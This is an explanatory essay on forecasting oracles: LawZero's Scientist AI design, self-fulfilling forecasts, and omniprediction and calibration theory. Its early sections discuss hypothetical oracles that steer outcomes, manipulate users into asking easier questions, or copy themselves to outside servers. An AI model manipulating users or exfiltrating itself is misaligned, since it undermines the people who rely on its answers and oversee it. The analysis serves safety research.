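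Fornasiere and colleagues describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They expect that removing any one pillar would substantially reduce the risk, and they aim for a system with high intelligence, few affordances and very little goal-directedness. The bank oracle has only one affordance, publishing a number, but that is enough to close a bank. Reducing the risk from an influential oracle therefore depends mostly on removing its goals.

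People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so a model trained directly on their text learns how they pursue goals as well as what they know. It also learns to repeat confident claims whether or not they are true. LawZero's remedy, contextualisation, rewrites most training text as a record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. It presents as fact only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements.

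For example, suppose a bank's chief executive announces that the bank is sound. The contextualised record contains the announcement, and the system has to infer whether the bank is sound. If 80 per cent of such banks are sound, and executives make this announcement at 99 per cent of sound banks and 90 per cent of unsound ones, the announcement raises the probability of soundness only from 0.80 to about 0.81. A hundred websites that merely copy the announcement shouldn't raise it further.

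Bengio and colleagues also require that, whenever a record reports a claim, the system consider that somebody may have made it because it is true. This gives the system practice in judging facts even in fields where almost all of the data are things people said. But Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation without giving an algorithm, so a developer would have to find a way to label an enormous body of text correctly. They also don't want to start from an existing language model, which would already have learned from text without these labels.

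The system has two parts, an estimator and a generator, which the July paper calls the Predictor and the Explainer. The generator produces hypotheses and arguments, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. For a question about whether a bank will have a run, the generator might produce the hypothesis that the bank has lost money on bonds. If the estimator gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.3, and gives a run a probability of 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false, then the overall probability of a run is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The asker can see the hypothesis along with this number.

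Fornasiere and colleagues think only the estimator needs to be neutral, because it assesses whatever the generator proposes. This is right for a perfectly coherent estimator, which would give 0.22 whether or not any hypothesis mentioned the bonds. A real estimator's answer may depend on which hypotheses it considers, so a biased generator could have some influence on the answer by leaving hypotheses out.

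### Training without feedback from the world

The estimator begins as a random network, which has no coherent goals. Training is meant to make it resemble an idealised scientist with no stake in how events turn out. Goals could still arise during training, so LawZero requires the training to be consequence-invariant.

In the July paper, the target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed data set. Training penalises the predictor only for departing from those probabilities. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes keeping whichever version of a model has forecast best since its release, which many developers would think harmless. For the bank with a 0.99 probability of a run if the predictor gives a high figure, that practice would favour the versions that cause runs. Developers may add outcomes observed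 after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

Bengio and colleagues also state the property mathematically. Take any reshuffling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves every probability under the prior. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question y and context x. In words, its answers do not change when someone relabels the futures in a way that the prior cannot detect. The posterior passes this test. It equals the prior probability of x, y and the data together, divided by that of x and the data, and the reshuffling changes neither number. A half-trained predictor will usually fail just by making lopsided errors, so they impose the condition on the training process instead.

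One of their examples shows what the condition rules out. A marker on a line moves one step left or right at each turn. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so an oracle could steer the marker and still be accurate. To bring it to +10, the oracle would forecast 3/4 whenever the marker was below +10 and 1/4 whenever it was above. Invariance forbids this because left and right are mirror images here. An oracle that forecasts 3/4 at −5 must forecast 1/4 at +5, but steering towards +10 requires 3/4 at both.

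Steering towards 0 is symmetrical, so the condition allows it. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which the paper does not analyse. The bank's two accurate answers are interchangeable in this sense only if the prior makes them equally probable, but a sensible prior would probably give a bank run a much lower probability than an ordinary week.

### A limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor

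Consequence-invariant training does not directly push the predictor towards a goal, but it might still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. The main theorem in the July paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this.

The designer first names a harmful event, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The system releases answers through a guardrail, which withholds those that it predicts would be too harmful. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers in this way raises the log-odds of the event by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering at all. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and adding 0.7 to them turns 1 per cent into about 2 per cent.)

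The next step is to sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when developers choose the network at random, before training. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

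The theorem holds because the dangerous share within each band is at most C × R, and the overall probability is an average over the bands. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could raise it a billionfold, the bound is 1, which holds for any probability.

So the safety case depends on showing that R and C are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly in practice. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it approves 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one predictor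 in 10^20,000 makes all 10,000.

The paper states that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the argument for a tiny R needs something close to independence. A network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might approve all 10,000 messages for that single reason. If one network in 1,000 at some loss level had this flaw, R would be at least 1/1,000. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

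The case for a small C rests on consequence invariance. Since training receives no signal about consequences, it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if danger were correlated with something it does reward, such as accuracy or coherence. This is plausible but unproven. A network that learns to predict planners well may develop mechanisms for planning, but it need not use them to pursue goals of its own.

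Researchers could test the claim about R by searching for dangerous predictors at a given loss level. Finding many would refute the claim, though a search that found none wouldn't prove it. Drawing networks at random wouldn't help much at low loss levels, because random networks almost never predict well. The paper suggests that sampling methods from statistical physics might help.

The wider safety case also assumes that the prior and the data are neutral, meaning that nobody chose them to steer events. It assumes too that the ideal posterior is safe behind the guardrail, which might not hold because many answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot. And the theorem uses the posterior's own probabilities to measure danger, so it doesn't cover any hazard that the data give no reason to suspect.

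Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They only partly solve the problem of a network that encodes information its answers leave out. For readers who doubt that C is small, they offer a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe to deploy as the posterior. This result does not guarantee the safety of a predictor whose training stops early.

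The paper's case is theoretical, and it leaves testing contextualisation and cautious forecasting to future work. One experiment it suggests is to fine-tune an existing language model with the Scientist AI's objective on contextualised data and see whether the model becomes safer and reasons more accurately. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues reported that the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating the components one at a time.

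### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

A perfectly disinterested predictor would still need a way to answer the depositors' question. It could estimate how likely a run would be if nobody saw the answer. Suppose this probability is 0.3. Publishing 0.3 keeps the depositors calm, so the real probability falls to 0.05 and the forecast is wrong but harmless. If the estimate were 0.6 instead, publishing it would start a panic and raise the probability to 0.95. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong situation, since the asker always intended to read it.

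LawZero asks a different counterfactual question, which is how likely a run would be if the oracle published a particular figure q. For our bank, the probability is 0.05 if q is below 0.5 and 0.95 otherwise. The predictor has nothing to choose, because it only describes how people would react to each possible report. It treats publication as an intervention in the causal-model sense, meaning that publication can change the future but is not evidence about the past. Training also blocks any learning signal from flowing back through the published answer.

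The scaffold, the ordinary software that controls which answers are released, then makes the choice. It searches for a figure that would still be the predictor's answer after publication, and for the bank it finds two, 0.05 and 0.95. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. One rule they allow is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, so here the scaffold would publish 0.05.

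This rule is sensible, but it isn't loss-agnostic, because somebody has decided that a bank run is a harm. A regulator who thinks the bank is insolvent might prefer an early run to a later, larger one. Still, an auditor can read a written rule, unlike a preference hidden in a network's weights. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest another rule, picking the answer that commits least about the future, but it doesn't help here because 0.05 and 0.95 are equally far from 0.5.

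Sometimes no figure is consistent with the probability that results from publishing it. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose published probability of a run is 0.5 or more, so that a run has a probability of 0.1 after such a figure and 0.9 after a lower one. Every published figure then differs from the resulting probability by at least 0.4. The July paper would let the scaffold release the figure with the smallest error, but an error of 0.4 is too large for most askers, and withholding the answer may be better.

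Heitzig proposes to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. Someone who reads a set may settle on one part of it and act on that, so the set should remain correct whichever part people adopt. If f(C′) is the probability of a run when people act on the report C′, the condition on the full report C is

C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C, including none of it }.

Several sets may satisfy this condition, but there is always a smallest one, and the oracle reports that.

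A developer can find this set for the bank by starting with the probability of a run if the oracle gives no answer, then adding the probabilities that would result from publishing. Suppose that depositors respond to the highest figure in the report, and that a run has a probability of 0.3 if the oracle gives no answer. The set begins as {0.3}. Publishing 0.3 would lower the probability to 0.05, so the set grows to {0.05, 0.3}. Publishing any part of this set leads to 0.05 or, if people adopt none of it, to 0.3, so there is nothing more to add. The oracle reports {0.05, 0.3}, the depositors stay calm, and the bank probably survives.

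This smallest set leaves out 0.95, although 0.95 is also a self-fulfilling forecast. Heitzig therefore offers a more even-handed version, which includes every single figure that would come true if published. For the bank, this set is {0.05, 0.3, 0.95}. The depositors react to 0.95, and the bank probably fails. The oracle has no discretion under either version, but whoever picks the version largely decides what happens to the bank. Heitzig describes the choice between them as a real modelling decision.

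The smallest set also depends on what people do when the oracle gives no answer. If the probability of a run were 0.6 in that case, the same steps would produce {0.6, 0.95} and a probable failure. Heitzig's own example is similar. A start-up's prospects improve or worsen with the published forecast, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. The probability with no forecast is 0.4, and the smallest set includes 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9.

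A set is also less useful to the asker. The depositor whose threshold is 0.1 can't apply it to {0.05, 0.3}, just as the campsite owner couldn't act on a range.

### What the training data leave open

These methods all assume that the predictor has information about how people would react to unpublished forecasts. The data may not contain that information, and may not even determine whether a trained oracle ignores its own influence.

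Suppose the developer has records of thousands of banks from before the oracle existed. One predictor reports the probability of a run if nobody publishes a forecast. Another reports a probability that will be accurate once published, and picks the lowest if there are several. A third does the same but picks the highest. No oracle influenced the banks in the records, so all three predictors give the same answers for them and get the same training score, and no test on those records can tell them apart. After release, they would report 0.3, 0.05 and 0.95 for our bank. The developer could get any of the three, depending on how the network generalises.

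Records of published forecasts would help only partly, because each bank has only one published figure and the outcome doesn't show what any other figure would have done. Heitzig lists this as an open question for set-valued answers. Publishing random figures for real banks would reveal how depositors react, but some of those figures would cause runs. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. The predictor would then have to apply what it learned from those situations to real banks.

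Fornasiere and colleagues can reply that their ideal target has no such gap, because the developer asks explicitly what would follow from each published figure, and the prior and data together fix a single answer. They also assume that future events obey the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This resolves the ambiguity in the question, so a predictor that matched the posterior would answer the question the developer asked. But if no oracle has ever published a high figure for a bank, the answer for a published figure of 0.95 comes mostly from the prior and from comparisons with other panics. They concede that getting accurate answers to these counterfactual questions is an open problem.

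### An agent whose actions are text

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a broader objection in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. They argue that an oracle that interacts with a lasting world is an agent whose actions are text, though it has less control over events than other agents. If its only goal is to minimise future prediction error, it still has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate users into asking easier questions.

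The bank with a probability of 0.99 is an example of the first incentive. The second would apply to an oracle that scores 0.21 on hard questions and 0.01 on easy ones. If half of its questions are hard, its average score is 0.11. It could improve that average to 0.01 without learning anything, by discouraging people from asking hard questions. A loss-agnostic guarantee would not stop this, because the forecasts could be perfectly calibrated on every question that people still asked.

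LawZero answers that the Scientist AI's training rewards agreement with a posterior based on a fixed data set, not low error on future questions, and that the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next. If the training works as intended, the predictor's answers still affect the world, but it doesn't choose them for their effects. The objection remains strong against any predictor whose developer scores it on live results, and commercial developers have an obvious reason to do that.

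Genewein and colleagues also expect economic pressure to favour systems that need less human oversight, and think the most influential ones will probably be autonomous agents. This casts doubt on whether people will stick to oracles, which is a separate question from whether an oracle can be free of goals.

### What each approach can offer the other

The July paper cites no research on omniprediction or multicalibration, so the connections between the two approaches are inferences from their definitions.

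Loss-agnostic guarantees could give users of the Scientist AI a measure of how much they would lose by acting on its errors. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor approaches the posterior as computation increases, and that confident mistakes become rare. They count a mistake as confident when the predictor reports a probability close to 0 or 1 and the posterior is clearly further from that extreme. A report of 0.3 when the posterior is 0.4 would not count, but it would lead the campsite owner to stay open when they should close. Calibration decision loss counts such errors, and its limits apply to any forecaster, however it was trained. Multicalibration could add checks within particular kinds of question. Both need outcomes to compare with the forecasts, so they would be of little use for catastrophes that have never happened.

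The Scientist AI, in turn, adds something the omniprediction guarantees lack, a reason to expect that nobody, including the oracle, is choosing among accurate answers for their effects. If that holds, follow-up questions would also protect the asker more reliably. Treating the publication of a forecast as an intervention also gives forecasts about people a definite meaning, which the standard definition of an omnipredictor does not.

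The two approaches conflict over learning from live outcomes. The omniprediction algorithms that forecast week by week learn from every result. This is harmless when the forecasts are about a river, but when they are about a bank, each forecast partly affects the next result, so constant updating comes close to the feedback loop that consequence invariance rules out.

Auditing raises the same problem. The July paper allows a developer to choose between versions of a system by their calibration on the fixed data set. A developer can also check the calibration of published forecasts for signs of trouble. But if the developer keeps the version with the best live record, this favors any version that made its own forecasts come true.

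## Who decides which decision problems the forecasts must serve

An omnipredictor's guarantee covers only the losses in a class that the developer fixed before training. The developer also fixes which outcome to forecast, which rules the forecasts have to match and, if people's decisions can change the outcome, which decisions to consider. Anyone whose problem falls outside these choices gets no guarantee. The objection is that developers still make some of the value judgements they claim to leave to users, at an earlier stage where users can't see them. The objection is more serious for some of these choices than for others.

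### Choosing what to forecast

So far, every loss in the river example has depended on whether the river floods. Suppose a swimming club also uses the river, and sewage contaminates the water in 40 of 200 weeks. The club loses 1 by cancelling a swim and 10 if its members swim in contaminated water, so its threshold is 0.1, the same as the farmer's. But even a perfect flood forecast is useless to the club, because contamination is equally common whatever the forecast. For all the club knows, the chance of contamination is 0.2 every week, so it cancels every swim and loses 200. Forecasts that identified the contaminated weeks would reduce the loss to 40.

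The flood forecaster could still be a perfect omnipredictor for every loss in its class, but no such class includes the club's loss, because that loss doesn't depend on flooding.

Developers will probably forecast whatever somebody already records. A river gauge records floods automatically, but contamination is recorded only if someone pays for tests. People who decided years earlier what was worth measuring therefore often determine which outcomes the oracle forecasts, though they may never have heard of it.

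A question-answering system has an advantage over a printed bulletin because each asker can name the outcome to forecast. But if the club asks, "Will the water be safe on Saturday?", somebody has to decide what "safe" means. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that bacteria exceed the legal limit and a 0.05 chance that the water makes a healthy adult ill. The club should cancel if it cares about the first outcome and swim if it cares about the second. An oracle that picks one definition without saying so makes the decision for the club. It could give both probabilities, but the club would have to work out which one matters to it.

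A question that nobody has asked before has no track record of its own, so the developer has to pool it with others, such as all questions about rivers or all questions about public health. The choice of pool affects how reliable the answer appears.

Some questions don't specify any outcomes, such as "What should the club know about the river this summer?" Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) mention one approach in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*. A language model can attach a probability that its text contains an error, and the user can then decide whether to trust the text or look for help. Whether the text contains an error is a yes/no outcome, so an auditor can score the probability for any answer. However, an answer without errors can still omit something the club may need to know, such as the risk of sewage in a summary of the summer's flood risks.

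### Advertising a class of losses

In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) are unusually open about the choice of losses. They imagine a forecaster who supplies one predictor of skin disease to many healthcare providers, each with its own treatments and priorities. The forecaster chooses a class of losses, makes the predictor reliable for that class, and advertises the class. Each provider then checks whether the class includes its own loss.

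The property that the forecaster advertises is decision calibration. It requires that

E[ℓ(ŷ, δ(p(x)))] = E[ℓ(y, δ(p(x)))].

Here y is the real outcome, ŷ is a simulated outcome drawn from the forecast probabilities, ℓ is any loss in the class, and δ is the best response to the forecast under any loss in the class with the same available actions as ℓ. Any provider whose loss is in the class therefore gets the "no surprises" guarantee and a limited form of "no regrets", meaning it can't do better by responding to the forecasts as a provider with another loss in the class would. Unlike omniprediction, decision calibration doesn't compare these responses with rules that use other facts about the patient.

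Some familiar kinds of calibration are the same as decision calibration for a very small class of decision problems. Confidence calibration, a common check on classifiers, requires only that the most likely answer be right as often as its predicted probability implies. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the same as decision calibration for people who either accept the top answer or decline to answer and take a fixed loss.

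Suppose an oracle gives a probability of 0.6 that the river stays normal, 0.35 that it covers only a footpath and 0.05 that it floods. The true probabilities are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35. The top answer is right 60 per cent of the time, so the oracle passes the confidence test. But the farmer sees a 0.05 probability of a flood, leaves the animals where they are, and loses an average of 3.5 a week instead of 1. Advertising the oracle as "calibrated" would mislead the farmer unless the forecaster also described the class.

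### Outcomes with many values

The farmer could avoid this trap by asking only whether the river will flood, because calibration on a yes/no question protects every asker. But a farmer with fields at ten heights needs a probability for each of ten bands of river level. To serve every possible loss over those bands, the oracle has to be calibrated for each complete forecast, which means that among the weeks with the same ten probabilities, each band must occur as often as predicted.

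The difficulty is the number of possible forecasts. The table shows this number when the oracle rounds each probability to a multiple of 0.1. The last column gives the approximate number of past cases that omniprediction needs for a permitted error ε of 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Bands of river level | Possible forecasts | Cases for omniprediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 1 million |
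| 10 | 92,378 | 100 billion |

With ten bands, an auditor who wanted 320 cases for each forecast, as in the earlier example, would need about 30 million weeks of records.

The last column uses a rate of 1/ε^(k+1) for k outcomes, from Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*. An earlier method, for a finite set of rival rules, needed about 1/ε^(4k+2). Hu, Tian and Yang explain that exponential growth with k is unavoidable for any method that, like theirs, reaches omniprediction through calibration and multiaccuracy. Other recent methods, for calibration alone, need data that grow only as a power of k, but exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. So if there are ten outcomes, a developer who wants to serve everyone must find an enormous amount of data or tolerate large errors, and one who can do neither must promise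 less.

### Fewer actions, or softer responses

Zhao and colleagues limit the number of actions a user can choose from, but not what the user stands to lose. The class of all losses has no limit on actions, so it includes decisions with an enormous number of options. A farmer who either moves the herd or leaves it has two options, while an insurer who can cover any combination of 20 river bands has more than a million.

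The farmer has only two possible actions, so doesn't need every forecast to be accurate. The average loss from moving or leaving the herd depends only on how often each outcome occurs in the weeks when the farmer takes that action, so errors in opposite directions within those weeks can cancel out. The developer must ensure that they cancel for every asker with two actions at once, including those who would divide the weeks differently. Zhao and colleagues show that the data needed for this grow only polynomially with the number of actions and the number of outcomes. Their method, which adjusts an existing predictor, led to better decisions than existing methods did on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

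A developer who sets a limit on the number of actions is choosing whom to serve. If the limit is five, the guarantee covers a farmer who can move either all 50 animals or none, but not one who can move any number of them.

A different problem arises when the oracle forecasts a quantity and the loss is not proportional to it. Suppose the expected river level is 2 metres. The river might be certain to reach 2 metres, or equally likely to reach 0 or 4. Someone whose damage rises in proportion to the level loses the same on average in both cases. But someone whose front door is at 3 metres is safe in the first case and has a 50% chance of a flooded house in the second. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, point out that risk-averse people often have such losses.

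The developer can forecast more features of the river level, such as its square or the chance that it passes each of many marks. But covering a broad class of losses may take a huge number of features, m. Tang and colleagues prove that if users always take the best response, an auditor needs on the order of √m cases to check decision calibration. Learning a decision-calibrated forecaster may need fewer, since one that always reports the overall average is decision-calibrated. But the usual methods for correcting a more informative predictor rely on such a check.

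If users respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × expected loss), the amount of data needed depends on the number of actions and the permitted error, but no longer on m. With β = 1, for example, the farmer moves the herd with probability 0.475 at a forecast of 0.09 and 0.525 at a forecast of 0.11, so a small change in the forecast no longer reverses the decision.

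Responding smoothly means the user sometimes chooses the worse option. At a forecast of 0.3, the smooth farmer leaves the herd on low ground 12 per cent of the time, although leaving it has an expected loss of 3 and moving it has a loss of 1. This adds about 0.24 to the expected loss each week. A larger β reduces the added loss but makes the response more abrupt. Economists use the same formula to model people who don't always choose the best option, so the guarantee may fit some real users quite well, though not those whose software computes the exact best response.

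### A loss that multicalibration misses

Even with a yes/no outcome, a multicalibrated forecast can fail an asker whose loss is not convex. Gopalan and colleagues give a counterexample in their 2021 paper. It can be adapted to a river with three gates. Each gate is open in a random half of the weeks, independently of the others, and the river floods whenever an even number of gates is open. The collection of rules contains every weighted sum of the gates.

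Each gate is open in half of the flood weeks and half of the dry weeks, so no weighted sum has any covariance with flooding. A forecast of 0.5 every week is therefore perfectly multicalibrated. An asker who loses 1 by acting when no flood comes, or by failing to act when one does, expects to lose 40 over 80 weeks if they have only this forecast. A neighbour who acts whenever two or more gates are open loses much less.

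| Gates open | Expected weeks | Flood? | Neighbour acts? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes | No | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | No | No | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | No | Yes | 10 |

The neighbour uses a score from the collection, the number of open gates minus 1.5, and acts when it is positive. The loss depends only on the sign of the score, which makes it non-convex. The proof for convex losses replaces the rival's varying scores with their average. Here the average score is 0 in both flood weeks and dry weeks, so averaging removes what made the rule useful.

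Omniprediction may still be possible for such a loss, despite the counterexample. If the developer adds the yes/no rule "two or more gates are open" to the collection, the search finds a covariance of 1/8. It then raises the forecast to 0.75 when the rule applies and lowers it to 0.25 when it doesn't, and the asker's loss falls to 20. But the developer has to anticipate both which facts people will use and how they will use them.

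### Which rules the forecasts have to match

Requiring forecasts to match every possible rule would be simpler, but it would make omniprediction as hard as estimating the true probabilities. Let D be the average distance between the forecast and the true probability. For proper losses between 0 and 1, Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the worst-off asker's average loss exceeds that of someone who knows the true probabilities by at least D²/210 and at most 2D. The lower limit is tiny, but it means that the excess loss can approach zero only if the forecasts approach the true probabilities.

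That quickly becomes impractical. If the true probability can vary in any gradual way with k measurements, the average error falls no faster than n^(−1/(k+2)), where n is the number of past cases. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with two measurements and 4,096 times as much with ten. With a suitably restricted comparison class, it takes about four times as much.

*Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) gives another reason for the restriction. Often nobody can estimate how far an omnipredictor's recommended actions are from the best possible ones, but a developer can test them against a rule on a list.

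Some restriction is therefore necessary, even though, as with the dam repairs, it leaves out anyone whose knowledge the developer didn't include. The comparison class also limits how many losses an oracle can serve. Liu and colleagues note that when outcomes follow no fixed pattern, a forecaster can serve all bounded proper losses at once if it is compared only with constant forecasts, which amount to fixed habits such as "always act". They proved that this is impossible when the forecaster is compared with just two simple rules that use the facts of the case. In that setting, a developer who promises to serve people with any stakes may be promising only that they will do about as well as they would by following a fixed habit.

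### When the decision changes the outcome

Unlike the farmer's decision, a sluice keeper's decision affects the river. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.3 if the sluice stays shut and 0.1 if the keeper opens it. The keeper assigns a loss of 10 to a flood and a loss of 1 to the fields that opening the sluice would spoil. Opening it has an expected loss of 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3 for keeping it shut, so the keeper should open it. If the loss from the spoiled fields were 2.5, opening the sluice would have an expected loss of 3.5, and the keeper should keep it shut.

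The keeper can't work out either answer from "0.3". The number doesn't measure how much opening the sluice would help, and it may not even be the risk with the sluice shut, since it could be an average over whatever keepers usually do.

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) discusses a similar problem in schools. Many American school districts use early-warning systems that estimate each pupil's chance of graduating, to help those at risk. If the help works, the pupil graduates and the original forecast looks wrong. A school that relies on a plain forecast can also help the wrong pupil. Suppose tutoring would raise one pupil's chance of graduating from 0.4 to 0.45 and another's from 0.6 to 0.85. A school that knows only their chances without tutoring may tutor the first pupil, who gains less.

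Their solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible decision. The keeper would receive two numbers, 0.3 for shut and 0.1 for open, and choose the action with the lower expected loss. A set of such forecasts is a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss in a class, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecasts does nearly as well as the best rule in the comparison class. Each rule's average loss includes the effects of its own decisions on the outcome.

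The same forecasts can serve people who want opposite things. A warden who wants the river to flood a wetland, and loses 10 if it doesn't, has an expected loss of 7 with the sluice shut and 9 with it open. The warden would keep it shut, using the same two probabilities that lead the keeper to open it.

Kim and Perdomo assume that the developer has data in which somebody assigned the decisions at random. Ordinary records can be badly misleading. Suppose half of 100 weeks have severe storms and half have mild ones, with these flood risks:

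| | Sluice shut | Sluice open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe storm | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mild storm | 0.1 | 0 |

Averaged over all the weeks, the risk of a flood is 0.3 with the sluice shut and 0.1 with it open. But past keepers opened the sluice in 45 of the severe weeks and only 5 of the mild ones. The records should therefore show about 9 floods in the 50 weeks with the sluice open and 7 in the 50 weeks with it shut. A developer who compared those frequencies would conclude that opening the sluice causes floods. If the records include the severity of each storm, the developer can correct for it, but keepers may also have reacted to signs that nobody wrote down.

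With random assignment, the number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of possible decisions and with 1/ε, and with the logarithm of the number of losses and rules. But computation grows in proportion to the number of losses.

Random assignment is a demanding requirement, because no town would let a coin toss decide whether to open its sluice before a severe storm. Keepers could randomise in weeks when either choice is acceptable, but they would learn little about dangerous weeks. A developer could run the experiment in a computer model of the river, though the guarantee would then apply only to the model.

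The theory also covers only yes/no outcomes and decisions that don't change who or what the oracle makes forecasts about. If a reliable sluice encouraged people to build houses on the flood plain, the theory would not cover that effect. Somebody also has to list the decisions, because a council can't learn what dredging the river would do from data on opening and shutting the sluice.

One person's decision can also change the correct forecast for another person. If the oracle tells the farmer 0.3 and the keeper then opens the sluice, the farmer's actual risk is 0.1, and moving the animals is no longer worthwhile. Like a forecast of a bank run, the farmer's forecast means little until somebody specifies how other people will react.

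### Losses that depend on many cases together

Omniprediction averages a loss over separate cases. A farmer who dreads losing the herd can express some caution by assigning a larger loss to that outcome. But omniprediction doesn't cover someone whose main concern is what happens over many cases together.

Suppose the organiser has four events in a season, a forecast of 0.3 for each, and reserves of 25. Going ahead every time has the lowest expected total loss, 12, compared with 24 for cancelling all four. But three or more floods would cost at least 30 and bankrupt the organiser. The chance of this is about 8 per cent if the weeks are independent, and 30 per cent if either all four events flood or none do. The weekly forecasts are the same in both cases. An organiser who wants above all to stay in business may prefer to cancel everything, and needs a forecast of the number of floods in the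 season. The oracle can provide one, but the number of floods has five possible values, and exactly which weeks flood has 16.

Fairness constraints can also make one decision depend on another. Suppose a council must keep the rate of false alarms equal in two villages. Whether it should warn one village at a forecast of 0.3 then depends on what it does in the other, so it can't choose a threshold from one village's losses alone. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* cites work that extends omniprediction to optimisation under constraints. The developer would presumably still need to treat each village as a group, because accurate forecasts for both villages combined don't determine the rate of false alarms in either one.

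### How cheaply a developer can add losses

The best reply to the objection is that serving more people often takes very little extra data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* gives a method for yes/no outcomes that needs almost no more data than a single loss does. It covers every loss of bounded variation, meaning that the total amount the loss rises and falls as the action goes from 0 to 1 is limited. This class includes all bounded losses that are convex, Lipschitz or proper, and many that are not convex.

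When the developer does have to list the losses, as in week-by-week forecasting without a fixed pattern, the list can be long, because the regret bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the product of the number of losses and the number of rules. With 1,000 rules, going from 10 losses to 1,000 raises the bound by only about 22 per cent.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) extends this to groups. It describes a hospital system in which an intensive care doctor, a discharge planner and an actuary all use forecasts about patients, but have different losses and care about different patients. For every loss in the loss class and within every listed group, a panpredictor does nearly as well as the best rule in the comparison class. The data needed grow with the logarithm of the product of the number of groups and the number of rules, so increasing that product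 from a thousand to a million only doubles the data needed. The amount of data does not depend on the number of losses, provided that they have bounded variation.

Forecasts may still be less accurate for small groups. The permitted error for a group that makes up a share P of all cases is ε/√P, so a group with 4 per cent of the cases can have five times the error allowed for the whole population. To remove that difference, a developer would need about 25 times as much data if the forecasts can be random, and about 125 times as much if they can't. Balakrishnan and colleagues also require somebody to specify the losses, groups and rules in advance.

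For yes/no questions about events that the asker can't influence, these results answer most of the objection about losses. Nobody has to guess that the farmer would lose 10 or that the organiser would lose 6 by cancelling. The developer's other choices matter more, because some additions reuse existing records and others need new ones:

| What somebody asks the developer to add | Does it need new records? | Extra data |
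|---|---|---|
| A loss, for a yes/no outcome | No | Little or none |
| A rule or a group | Only if it uses facts that nobody recorded | Little, but more for small groups |
| An outcome | Yes, unless somebody already records it | A separate record of that outcome |
| A decision that changes the outcome | Yes, ideally with random assignment | Grows with the number of decisions |

### People whose problem is not on the list

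If a group of farmers asks the developer to check the forecasts for their valley, the developer can usually do so with little work and would need a good reason to refuse. The swimming club is in a weaker position because somebody has to start testing the water, and collecting enough results to train or check a forecast may take years. A developer who consults only existing customers will probably hear from the farmers but not from the swimmers, who have no reason to use a flood forecast.

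A system that recommends actions would not help the club either, because its developers would have to make the same choices about outcomes and rules, and choose a loss as well. The objection is therefore a poor reason to prefer recommendations to forecasts, but it does justify doubting a developer who claims that an oracle's forecasts serve everyone.

The advertisement that Zhao and colleagues imagine would help if developers wrote it in ordinary language. Few people can tell whether their loss has bounded variation. But the club can see that a guarantee about flooding doesn't cover contamination, and a sluice keeper can see whether the forecast assumes the sluice is open or shut. A developer could publish the outcomes, groups and decisions the system covers, along with the requests it has refused.

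The choice of which new outcomes to record is harder to leave to the developer, because it determines whom the oracle can serve for years afterwards. Public bodies already decide which rivers to gauge and which beaches to test, and people can at least lobby them. A private developer has little reason to pay for a record that only a few people need.

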